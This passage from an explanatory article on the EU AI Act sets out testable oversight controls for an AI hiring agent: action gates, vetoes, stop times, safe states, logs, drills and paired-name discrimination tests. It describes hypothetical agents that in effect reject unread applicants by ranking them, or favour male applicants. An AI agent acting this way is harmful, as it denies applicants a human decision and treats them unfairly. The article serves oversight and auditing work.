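| Looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating recruiters' characteristics | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Produces risk scores from background checks | High-risk | It profiles applicants and heavily influences who advances |

A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. The record must explain the system's intended purpose, why the use is on the high-risk list, which exception applies, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

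The data an agent uses can affect its risk class, although a veto can't. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but under its draft, a credit score based only on business data doesn't evaluate a natural person, even if the business is not a separate legal entity. On that reading, the manufacturer's credit agent is high-risk if it examines a sole trader's personal finances, but not if it examines only the business accounts. This distinction may be impossible to apply to a sole trader who uses one bank account for everything.

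The Commission might still clarify such points in its guidelines on high-risk classification. It published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, but by early December there was no sign of a final text. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Commission adopted its final guidelines on transparency on 20 July. Even the final guidelines on classification won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

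### A scope line that an assessor can test

Suppose the manufacturer also buys an agent to screen job applicants. Nannini and colleagues write that such agents screen and rank CVs, question applicants by chat, schedule interviews, and draft invitation and rejection emails, using the applicant database, a calendar and an email system. This agent is high-risk, and an assessor would learn almost nothing about it from an exclusion of "decision automation without operator oversight". The provider and the manufacturer could replace that exclusion with six specific ones.

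| Item | Scope line | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Actions excluded | The agent can't reject an applicant, close or hide an application, or change the selection criteria | Attempt each action with the agent's own access rights, by every available route |
| Actions gated | Shortlists, invitations and rejection emails wait until a recruiter approves them | Leave requests unanswered for a weekend and check that nothing has gone out |
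| Who may veto | Either of two named recruiters can block an action, and a named deputy can when both are away | Try to approve from other accounts, then have one recruiter approve and the other block |
| Time to stop | Within 60 seconds of a stop order, no message goes out and no record changes | Stop the agent at random moments and read the mail server's and database's own logs |
| Safe state | Every undecided application waits for a recruiter, and booked interviews stand | Compare the number of applications before and after the stop |
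| Evidence kept | The agent's proposal and the recruiter's decision, name, reason and time, for at least six months | Reconstruct 20 randomly chosen decisions from the log alone |

The assessor should run these tests on a copy of the systems, using invented applicants, so that no real person is rejected by mistake.

The first line is the hardest to get right, because an agent can reject people without sending a rejection. If it ranks 400 applications and the recruiter reads only the top 20, it has effectively rejected the other 380. The Commission similarly treats analysis that influences access to later stages as filtering. Rejecting an application that nobody opened is also likely to count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The assessor should therefore check whether a recruiter opened each application before the company turned it down.

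The recruiter would need 19 hours to read all 380 applications at three minutes each. If the recruiter instead read a random 60 and found none suitable, up to 5 per cent of the 380, or 19 people, might still be suitable, at 95 per cent confidence. A sample can show whether the agent ranks well, but the unread applicants still wouldn't get a human decision. If the manufacturer can't spare the 19 hours, it could reduce the number of applications with simple published criteria that need no agent, such as a required licence.

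For the gate, the assessor should also check that an approval applies only to what the recruiter saw. If the recruiter approves a shortlist of ten and the assessor changes one name before the invitations go out, the program should ask her again. The veto test should include the hiring manager's account, because a manager desperate to fill a post has a reason to release an invitation the recruiter has blocked.

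The number of stop tests needed depends on what the provider wants to claim. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of stops work within 60 seconds, the assessor needs 59 successes and no failures. At two minutes per attempt, a script can run these tests in about two hours. The tests leave out the time recruiters need to notice a fault and order a stop, which only a drill can measure.

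The assessor can check the safe state by counting applications. If the assessor submits 200 and stops the agent partway through, the applications that people have decided and those still waiting should add up to 200. If the total is 198, two applications have been lost, and nobody would have told the applicants. The application deadline should also stay the same, so that a stop on the last evening doesn't shut anyone out.

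The assessor should test the evidence without help from the recruiter, who may remember reasons she never recorded. If the log shows that she rejected an applicant but omits the agent's recommendation, the assessor can't tell whether she decided independently.

### Whether an assessment shows that a control works

The usual objection is that these assessments record that a control exists but not what it does. Two companies can give identical answers about human review and stop buttons even if one can halt its agent in 40 seconds and the other needs three hours. In the Commission's background-check example, human review is formally part of the process, but in practice the risk scores largely determine who advances. An assessor who only confirmed that a review step existed would have passed the process.

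Most questionnaires describe human review without showing how well it works, but drills and logs can supply that evidence. Suppose the assessor adds 50 invented, well-qualified applicants whom the agent recommends rejecting, and the recruiters overrule the agent on 20 of them. They caught 40 per cent of the mistakes in the drill, and their true catch rate is probably between 26 and 55 per cent. The manufacturer can then expect human review to miss roughly half of such mistakes or more.

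Assessors need a different test for discrimination, since human oversight didn't filter it out in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. They can submit 200 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Suppose the agent treats both applicants alike in 188 pairs and favours the man in 11 of the other 12. An agent with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Such a result is a good reason to stop the agent, even though each recommendation might have looked acceptable to the recruiter.

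Recruiters will probably read applications more carefully during a drill if they know that an assessor is watching. Logs from ordinary weeks can show this. If the recruiters spent two minutes on each application during the drill but four seconds the week before, the drill measured what they can do rather than what they normally do. The assessor needs both the drill and the logs, because the logs don't show which decisions were right.

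The company usually pays the assessor and may prefer a short report with no failures. The company can make the result more credible by publishing the test procedure and raw counts, so that a customer or an authority can repeat the tests. The report should also name the versions of the model and agent program tested. A script can repeat the gate, stop and safe-state tests overnight after every update. Measuring the recruiters' catch rate takes hours of their time, so the manufacturer might repeat that test only when the provider changes the model or the recruiters change.
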